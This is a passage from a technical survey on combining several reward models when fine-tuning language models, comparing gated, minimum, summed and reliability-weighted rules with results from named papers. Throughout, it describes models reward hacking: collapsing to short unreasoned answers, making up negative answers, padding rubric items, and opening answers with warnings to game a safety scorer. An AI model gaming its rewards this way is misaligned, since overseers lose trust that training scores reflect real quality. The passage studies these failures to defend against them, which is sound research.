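The main runs used $\lambda = 1$. As $\lambda$ grows, the reward for a correct but long answer shrinks towards zero, and the rule approaches $R_P R_A$, which equals the minimum when both rewards are 0 or 1. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model with the brevity reward, and none of the runs collapsed. At $\lambda = 4$, a correct but long answer gets only 0.2, yet single-attempt accuracy was 25%, twice that of the model trained on the minimum. A small reward for the hard task was therefore enough to keep the model reasoning. GRPO's normalization helps because 0.2 counts as much as 1 when every other answer in the group gets 0.

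In the negative-answer setting, by contrast, no response can earn both rewards on the 95% of problems whose correct answer isn't negative. A perfect solution and a made-up negative number both get a minimum of zero on those problems, so the minimum can't average more than about 0.05, however good the model is. A model that solves every problem would score the same as one that solves only those with negative answers. This is a tie between good and bad optima, which the paper's definition of multi-reward hacking excludes. But because of the tie, the minimum does nothing to stop a habit learned on the 5% from spreading to the other problems, as may have happened in the larger model.

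This setting supports the critics' argument about measurement. The flawed reward scores correct, non-negative answers lower than the correctness reward does, so it determines the minimum for most correct answers. Before training, it was also lower on average, at 0.007 against 0.068 for correctness on the smaller model.

All these runs took the minimum for each response. Had they taken the minimum over average scores instead, training would have switched from brevity to correctness as soon as short answers became more common than correct ones. On the smaller model, that could have happened at around 7%, long before the model stopped reasoning. The switch might have prevented the brevity collapse, but the paper doesn't test it. Using average scores would help less with negative answers. A model that solves half the problems and can't tell which ones it will get wrong would maximize the lower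 average by negating about a third of its answers, which would cut its accuracy from 50% to about 33%.

### Choosing which reward to trust

The gated rule requires a primary reward. The full method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), selects this reward, called the anchor, by testing how far each reward moves the model. It trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measures the copy's KL divergence from the starting model, per token of the copy's own responses. The reward with the smallest divergence becomes the anchor. TAG then discards the copies and trains the starting model on the gated reward.

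A model exploiting a reward often does something it almost never did before, such as answering every problem with the same negative number. Measuring the divergence on the copy's responses is meant to make this behavior stand out, since the starting model's text would rarely contain it. On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, measuring on the starting model's text would have made brevity the anchor.

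TAG selected the correctness reward in all eight tests on the Qwen models, four in mathematics and four in programming. The auxiliary rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness reward did. In the programming tests, the auxiliary reward favored programs that ran quickly. Its extreme version rewarded programs that exited within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. With that version, training on the sum of the rewards reduced pass@4 to 0 on the smaller model and 0.108 on the larger. TAG reached 0.335 and 0.585, close to the scores from training on correctness alone.

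If the anchor is the primary reward, a second theorem guarantees that the simplified policy converges to the primary-favoring action for any positive $\lambda$, provided that $\rho$ is above zero and $\eta$ is below 1. A short wrong answer gets no higher reward than a long wrong one, so brevity alone never produces a positive advantage. In the mathematics runs, TAG cut response lengths by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but it also lowered pass@4 by 3 to 5 points. Short answers were still unreliable. On the smaller model, 39% of all responses were short and wrong, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone.

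Before TAG, Liu and colleagues had tested a length reward given only for correct answers, which matches the gated rule with $\lambda = 1$ apart from a factor of two. Under ordinary GRPO, the gate raised their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 50.2% to 53.3%, but accuracy on the four other benchmarks stayed the same or fell by about a point. The share of AIME answers over the length limit rose from 2% to 29%. The gate did better when they normalized each reward separately before adding them, raising AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. The ungated sum hadn't collapsed in these experiments, perhaps because 4,000 tokens leave room to reason, so the gate had less to correct.

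*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses a gate for similar reasons when training search agents. It adds a reward for well-supported citations only if the final answer is correct. Without that condition, some incorrect answers would get a positive advantage in groups with few correct answers, and such groups are common early in training.

TAG's method of choosing the anchor is less well tested than the gate. The experiments used only synthetic auxiliary rewards and always had a single primary reward, which was an exact check. An assistant that must be correct, courteous and safe may have no single quality that should control the others. Li and colleagues also warn that a small divergence doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

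The method could choose badly if a trick is already common. In the paper's simplified case, a copy that has fully learned an action has a divergence of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the action's probability under the starting model. Suppose an assistant opens 30% of its answers with a warning and solves 5% of its problems. Learning to always open with a warning would give a divergence of 1.2, while learning to always solve the problem would give 3.0. The gameable safety model would become the anchor because its divergence is lower. A reward model that is mostly noise might also become the anchor, because it gives training no consistent direction and may hardly change the model.

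### Other comparisons of joint and summed rewards

The negative-answer runs seem to be the only published ones that compare the minimum with a sum after deliberately making one of several rewards faulty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is the most similar work. It trained Qwen3-4B to give medical advice, with an AI judge checking each response against a list of criteria. One version awarded points for each criterion separately. Another sorted the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, into two to five groups and awarded points for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. Each group's score is therefore the minimum of its criteria's scores.

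The untrained model scored 54.1 on physician-written criteria that were kept out of training. Training on the sum lowered the score to 26.0 and made responses about four times as long. Grouping the criteria gave 34.9, and rewriting them all as a single all-or-nothing test gave 36.9. These two joint rules therefore recovered about a third of the loss. A check before training suggests why. Naming a relevant item in a response without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points but barely changed the grouped reward.

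A strict minimum wasn't necessary for this improvement. Giving partial credit within rewritten groups produced a score of 36.3, and asking the judge to read the whole list and give one overall score produced 36.7. In all of these versions, no criterion earns points by itself. The all-or-nothing test also had the weakness seen in the brevity runs, since in about two thirds of its groups all the responses received identical rewards. Some of the criteria were easy to satisfy without giving good advice, but the researchers hadn't made any of them less accurate than the rest.

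*Stop Summation* (2025) compares the two rules within a single reward model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. When training added up the step scores, the language model learned to produce more of the thinking steps that the reward model scored highly, without solving the problems. The paper recommends basing credit on the lowest-scoring step instead. Because the same reward model scores every step, the experiment can't show what happens when one reward model is worse than another. The ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues can't show this either. That includes a repeat with 35% of the labels wrong, in which the ensembles still helped.

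## Whether estimated reliability can correct the weights

Developers who know which reward model is least reliable can give it less weight, instead of training on the lowest score. Several teams have tried to estimate reliability automatically. Their methods use different signs to identify an unreliable reward, and some would raise a reward's weight where others would lower it.

### Entropy as a sign of a bad rule

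Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, reduce the weight of safety rules whose ratings are widely spread. They chose ten rules, such as preventing discrimination, and had a 70-billion-parameter language model rate the responses in 70,000 human comparisons on each rule. A rule's accuracy is how often it rates the response people preferred above the other one. Its entropy is

$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \log p_k(z)$$

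where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses that get rating $z$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore sets the weights at

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 2$. This is a mild correction. If ratings can take 11 values, entropy can't exceed 2.4, so no rule gets more than 3.3 times the weight of another.

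The resulting reward model ranked 88.5% of the safety pairs in RewardBench correctly, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. About three quarters of the gain came from one of the five sets of prompts, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base model, overall accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights. Li and colleagues did not train a language model on the combined reward, so the results don't show whether the weights resist reward hacking. A safety model that consistently gives high scores to answers with a warning could have low entropy and get a large weight.

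Entropy is also an indirect measure of reliability. A rule that accurately sorts responses into ten equally common grades has an entropy of 2.3, and ENCORE gives it a third of the weight it gives a rule that rates every response the same. The paper's theorem shows that weights learned from human comparisons stay near zero for a rule that doesn't rate better responses higher. It treats such a rule as having maximal entropy, but doesn't prove that high entropy makes a rule uninformative. The evidence for that link is the correlation across ten rules.

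### Spread as a sign of unfinished learning

Stage-aware weighting does the opposite. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, argue that once a model has mastered an objective, its responses all score about the same and the remaining differences are mostly noise. Widely spread scores mean there is still something to learn. SAW measures the spread by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and makes each reward's weight proportional to it:

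$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j/\mu_j}$$

The paper illustrates the idea with four responses. The first reward is close to 1 for all of them, with a coefficient of variation of about 2%. The second is 0.04 for one response and 0 for the rest. If training adds the two rewards, small fluctuations in the first cancel the credit that the one promising response should get. The second reward has a coefficient of variation of 173%, so SAW would give it about 99% of the weight. That helps if the 0.04 reflects a real improvement, but if it is a scoring error, SAW gives nearly all the weight to that error.

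Dividing by the mean also gives more weight to rewards with low average scores. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, with success rate $p$, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so a reward that succeeds 10% of the time gets 90% of the weight when paired with one that succeeds 90% of the time. SAW can therefore behave much like a minimum over average scores. SAW is also sensitive to offsets, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because adding a constant to a reward changes its mean but not its standard deviation.

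SAW's measured gains were small. With ordinary GRPO, it raised accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark from 32.6% to 33.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Scores for summaries of Reddit posts rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20, as rated by the same AI judge that supplied the training rewards. All the experiments used two rewards. SAW added less than 3% to the training time.

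Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, also treat a large spread as a strong learning signal. They normalize each reward within a group of responses to get an advantage $A_k$, then weight it by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

$$A = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k A_k}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}$$

However, $\sigma_k A_k$ is just the reward minus its group average, so the numerator is the plain weighted sum of rewards minus its average. DVAO therefore ranks the responses to a question exactly as that sum does, and does not correct the balance between a reliable reward and a noisy one. It changes only the size of the update, which is smaller for questions on which the rewards conflict. This may still be useful. On mathematics problems with a length limit, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 42.2% accuracy with DVAO and 39.0% with the plain sum.

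A third approach adjusts each reward's weight by how far its average score is from the maximum, regardless of spread. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the fraction of the reward's range already achieved. This improved correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons with a method that weights normalized rewards equally. They warn that the remaining range may not be attainable. In the earlier example of an answer key with a fifth of its answers wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 0.80. With $\gamma = 1$, the multiplier for that reward would stay ten times as large as the multiplier for a reward that had reached 0.98.

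### Separating noise from real differences

Suppose two reward models both average 0.5, but model A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and model B's have one of 0.3. SAW gives B 75% of the weight. If the scores are finely graded, tripling the spread adds about 1.1 to the entropy, so ENCORE gives B only 37%. The right weight depends on where B's extra spread comes from. If it all reflects real differences in quality, developers who value both qualities equally should weight the scores equally. If the true qualities vary equally and B's extra spread is random noise, only a ninth of B's variance is real and B should get 10% of the weight.

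Scoring the same response several times can distinguish these cases, provided that the errors change from one scoring to the next. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR^2*, apply this to AI judges that check responses against a list of yes-or-no criteria. If $q$ is the probability that the judge passes a given response on one criterion, the variance of single verdicts across responses is

$$\text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

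The first term is real variation between responses, at least as this judge sees them, and the second is the judge's inconsistency. Suppose half the responses always pass one criterion and the other half always fail it, while on another criterion the judge effectively flips a coin. With one verdict per response, both criteria have a variance of 0.25 and look the same. With five verdicts per response, the first criterion gives only unanimous results, while the second gives mostly split ones.

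*RAR^2* uses five verdicts on each of 16 responses. If $\phi$ is the share of the single-verdict variance that comes from real differences, the share for an average of $K$ verdicts is

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1 + (K-1)\phi}$$

The method drops a criterion unless it can be established with sufficient confidence that $\rho_5$ is at least one half, which requires $\phi$ to be at least one sixth. Criteria that pass keep their original weights.

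Yin and colleagues compared *RAR^2* with three alternatives. One used all the criteria and also averaged the repeated verdicts. ARL trained on one class of criteria at a time. POW3R favored criteria on which the responses differed, without checking whether the differences were repeatable. Averaged over five sets of test questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.6 with all criteria, 31.3 with ARL, 32.1 with POW3R and 33.7 with *RAR^2*. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 43.9, 44.6, 45.6 and 47.5. Favoring criteria on which the responses differed therefore helped, and removing the unrepeatable part of those differences helped further. On medical questions, the advantage of *RAR^2* over POW3R grew from 4.3% to 6.7% when the judge reasoned less.

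A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Making the judge always choose its most likely next word improved consistency, but agreement with human experts fell by more than 15% relative to careful reasoning. Repeating the judgment also can't reveal an error that every verdict shares. This method can't be applied directly to an ordinary reward model, because the model gives the same response the same score every time.

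For such models, developers have to vary something else, such as the wording of the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) varies the wording for vision-language reward models that estimate progress on a described task. Averaging scores over paraphrases of the description reduced the error, though the scores still changed with the wording. Training the reward model to give equivalent descriptions similar scores improved both consistency and accuracy.

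### Weights learned from trusted answers

A small set of trusted judgments can measure accuracy directly, which none of the methods based on spread can do. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use one to combine several scores for the same response. Their method, a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), makes the probability of choosing response $y$ proportional to

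$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \omega_i s_i(y)\Big)$$

Each $s_i$ is either a reward model's score for the response or the log-probability a language model gives the response. To set the weights $\omega_i$, the team samples many responses to 200 questions, evaluates them with a trusted reward, and adjusts the weights to raise the average trusted reward of the responses SLOP would choose.

For two possible answers, the best weights have a formula. Let $\mu$ hold the average margin by which each score favors the correct answer, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of those margins. If the margins are normally distributed, the best weights are proportional to

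$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

With independent errors, each weight is the average margin divided by its variance. If two scores both favor the correct answer by 1 point on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the first should get nine times the weight of the second. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weights are in the ratio 15 to −1. The noisier score gets a negative weight even though it favors correct answers, because subtracting it cancels part of their shared error. This is reasonable when choosing between existing answers, but it could be dangerous in reinforcement learning, because the model could earn reward by lowering a score that normally indicates quality.

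In one experiment, researchers paired a vision-language model with an artificial reward that favored the wrong answer to a science question at a rate they controlled. As the reward became less accurate, SLOP relied more on the language model's own confidence. When the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the rate for guessing, its weight became negative, or zero if the researchers ruled out negative weights. A measured error rate can therefore correct the weights, at least when the errors are random and the system chooses from a fixed list of answers.

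The method also worked when four small language models scored one another's solutions to school mathematics problems. When Qwen2 wrote the solutions, calibrated weights selected a correct one 66.0% of the time, compared with 56.0% for equal weights and 63.2% for the best of the simpler scoring rules. When the strongest model wrote them, equal and calibrated weights tied at 84.3%. Using the covariance formula to estimate weights from the same 200 questions was riskier. When Gemma-3 wrote the solutions, the formula's weights gave 43.4%, slightly worse than sampling without selection, while directly calibrated weights gave 62.8%. The scores were so strongly correlated that small errors in the covariance matrix caused large errors in its inverse.

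For the assistant, the 200 trusted judgments would have to cover correctness, tone and safety separately, or include an overall judgment of how to trade them off. They would also become outdated, because a safety model that is accurate on the assistant's original answers may fail once the assistant has learned in training to open with warnings. Developers would therefore need to judge new answers as training proceeds.

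*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) does something similar for agents that take many steps to finish a task. A learned model predicts from each step whether the agent will succeed, and these predictions are compared with the actual outcomes during training. If 30% of attempts succeed, predicting 0.3 every time gives an average squared error of 0.21, so a useful predictor must have a lower error. If it doesn't, training uses the actual outcome instead. This check requires a reliable outcome, which is often unavailable for tone and safety. TAG's test of how far each reward moves the model doesn't require a trusted outcome, but it also doesn't measure the reward's accuracy.

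### How a penalty can reverse the correction

Another way to allow for uncertainty is to subtract a penalty from the score, as Coste and colleagues did for disagreement within one ensemble. If the scores measure different qualities and the minimum is then taken, the penalty has the opposite effect from a reliability weight.

Suppose a response scores 0.6 on a well-measured objective and 0.7 on a poorly measured one, with penalties of 0.05 and 0.30. Before penalties, the minimum selects the well-measured objective. After penalties, the scores are 0.55 and 0.40, so it selects the poorly measured one. All the optimization pressure then falls on the poorly measured objective until its score before penalties is 0.25 above the other's, because the difference in penalties works like a downward offset to its score.

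A soft minimum allows a direct comparison between penalties and weights. Its weighted form is

$$R = -\tau \log \sum_i w_i e^{-r_i/\tau}$$

The table uses $\tau = 0.1$ for the soft minimum. The reliability weights are inversely proportional to the penalties, so the first objective gets six times the weight of the second.

| Rule | Share of the well-measured objective | Share of the uncertain objective |
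|---|---|---|
| Strict minimum | 100% | 0% |
| Strict minimum after penalties | 0% | 100% |
| Soft minimum | 73% | 27% |
| Soft minimum after penalties | 18% | 82% |
| Soft minimum with reliability weights | 94% | 6% |

In this formula, dividing an objective's weight by six has the same effect on the shares as adding 0.18 to its score. A low reliability weight therefore acts as a bonus to an uncertain objective's score, whereas the penalty subtracts from it. The bonus shrinks as $\tau$ decreases, and the strict minimum ignores the weights altogether. Multiplying the scores by their weights before taking the strict minimum doesn't solve this. With weights of 0.86 and 0.14, the two scores become 0.51 and 0.10, so the uncertain objective is again the lower one.

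The penalty can help manage risk. If the second objective's true score could be as low as 0.40, a developer who wants every quality to be acceptable has reason to work on that objective. But the penalty doesn't reduce the influence of an unreliable reward model.

Shrinking is a better fit for random noise. Instead of subtracting a penalty, developers can move each score towards that objective's average $m$:

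$$\hat{r} = m + \rho\,(r - m)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the variance in the scores that is real rather than noise. In the earlier example of five equally good objectives, one was measured with noise as large as the true variation. That objective gave the lowest score on 26% of responses, more than its equal share of 20%. Shrinking its scores halfway to their average reduces this to 15%. This overcorrects slightly, because the shrunken scores vary less than the true ones. Shrinking also doesn't correct an offset in the average itself.

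### Mixing a trusted score with the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, combine caution with an estimate of reliability for a single overall reward. Their reward model has five output heads on a shared base, and each head gives a mean and a standard deviation. The mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation becomes the nominal reward. Training then maximizes

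$$\lambda \, r_{\text{nominal}} + (1-\lambda) \min_i r_i$$

together with a KL penalty. If the most confident head gives a response 0.7 and the lowest head gives 0.3, the combined reward at $\lambda = 0.4$ is 0.46. The heads learn from numerical ratings in a way meant to keep their scales consistent, which reduces the problem of different zeros.

After 800 steps of PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on the mixture gave higher average accuracy than training on the nominal reward alone, by 2.4 points at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 2.0 points at $\lambda = 0.6$. The benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, not the preferences that the reward model had learned. Yan and colleagues also found that training on the lowest head gave better results than training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. This supports the view that overrating does more harm than underrating.

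However, the method uses confidence only to choose the nominal score, so the minimum can still come from the least confident head. At $\lambda = 0.4$, that head could receive 60% of the optimization pressure. The damage is limited because all five heads measure the same thing, unlike the assistant's three reward models.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (*Pessimism's Paradox*, 2026) report that caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward, and treated answer accuracy as the true reward. To measure hacking, they divided each reward by its starting value and added up the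 difference whenever the proxy was higher. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38.

This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The proxy was behind the true reward for most of training, and in the run with the lowest $\beta$ the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was almost zero. Entropy after DPO was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three cases, which doesn't fit the proposed explanation that a larger $\beta$ makes the model's answers less varied. In the appendix's derivation, entropy instead rises with $\beta$. The penalty for drifting in the second stage also scaled with $\beta$, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

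The paradox also concerns a different kind of caution. Sahoo and colleagues tested keeping a model close to its starting point, not taking a minimum across reward models or penalizing their disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies caution about the reward itself, and derives bounds that favor pessimistic selection over ordinary best-of-n in a simplified case with normally distributed responses and a linear reward.

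### An ensemble for each quality

Developers could get the benefits of both approaches by training an ensemble for each quality, combining the scores within each ensemble, and then applying a cautious rule across the qualities. This need not take a prohibitive amount of compute, since *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes ensembles whose members share most of their parameters. It combines their scores using either the mean or a lower confidence bound, which is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

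The inner rule matters because the outer minimum compares the scores it produces. In the earlier example, where an answer deserves 0.7 for both correctness and safety, taking the lowest score within each ensemble gave averages of 0.64 for correctness and 0.47 for safety, only because the safety models disagreed more. Using the mean within each ensemble removes that bias, because both scores then average 0.7. But it also removes the protection against answers that only some of the safety models overrate.

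A compromise would be to penalize only unusual disagreement. On ordinary answers, the lowest safety score is about 0.23 below the average and the lowest correctness score is about 0.06 below. Adding these amounts back raises both scores to 0.7. If training then produced answers on which the safety models disagreed twice as much as usual, the adjusted safety score would fall to about 0.47, and the outer minimum would fall with it. The adjustments would have to be calculated from answers written before training, or the growing disagreement would gradually count as normal.

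No published experiment seems to have tested this kind of two-level rule with one ensemble made less reliable than the others. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) considers similar rules across objectives: the minimum, a rule that allows for uncertainty, and one that optimizes a low quantile. It warns that the minimum may be too conservative. These rules cover only the outer half of the two-level design.

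### When the uncertain objective matters most

Reducing the weight of an unreliable reward model also reduces the protection for whatever it measures. If correctness has six times the weight of safety because the safety model is noisy, an assistant can increase its total reward by giving up almost 0.6 points of measured safety for 0.1 points of correctness. The lower weight makes safety itself count for less in training, even if the developers meant only to discount a noisy measurement.

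For this reason, *RAR^2* lets developers protect a criterion on normative grounds, and then keeps it however inconsistent the verdicts are. It also keeps criteria when there is too little evidence to judge them. Protection preserves the criterion's weight but also all the noise in its verdicts, so it works best when developers combine it with other safeguards.

One option is to limit how far the assistant can move from its starting behavior, with a tighter limit when a reward is less reliable, as in the max-min method of Liu, Sun and Zheng. This protects safety if the starting model is already safe. If it isn't, the developers need a score they can trust enough to use for improving the model.

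Measuring safety more reliably avoids having to choose between ignoring it and training on noise. For a criterion with $\phi = 1/6$, averaging five independent verdicts raises the reliable share of the variance from 17% to 50%. Averaging seven would raise it to 58% but cost 40% more, and in experiments by Yin and colleagues, going from five verdicts to seven lowered performance in three of four settings. Beyond five verdicts, the money is probably better spent on human ratings of the answers the safety model scores highest, because human ratings could also reveal a mistake that the judge repeats every time.
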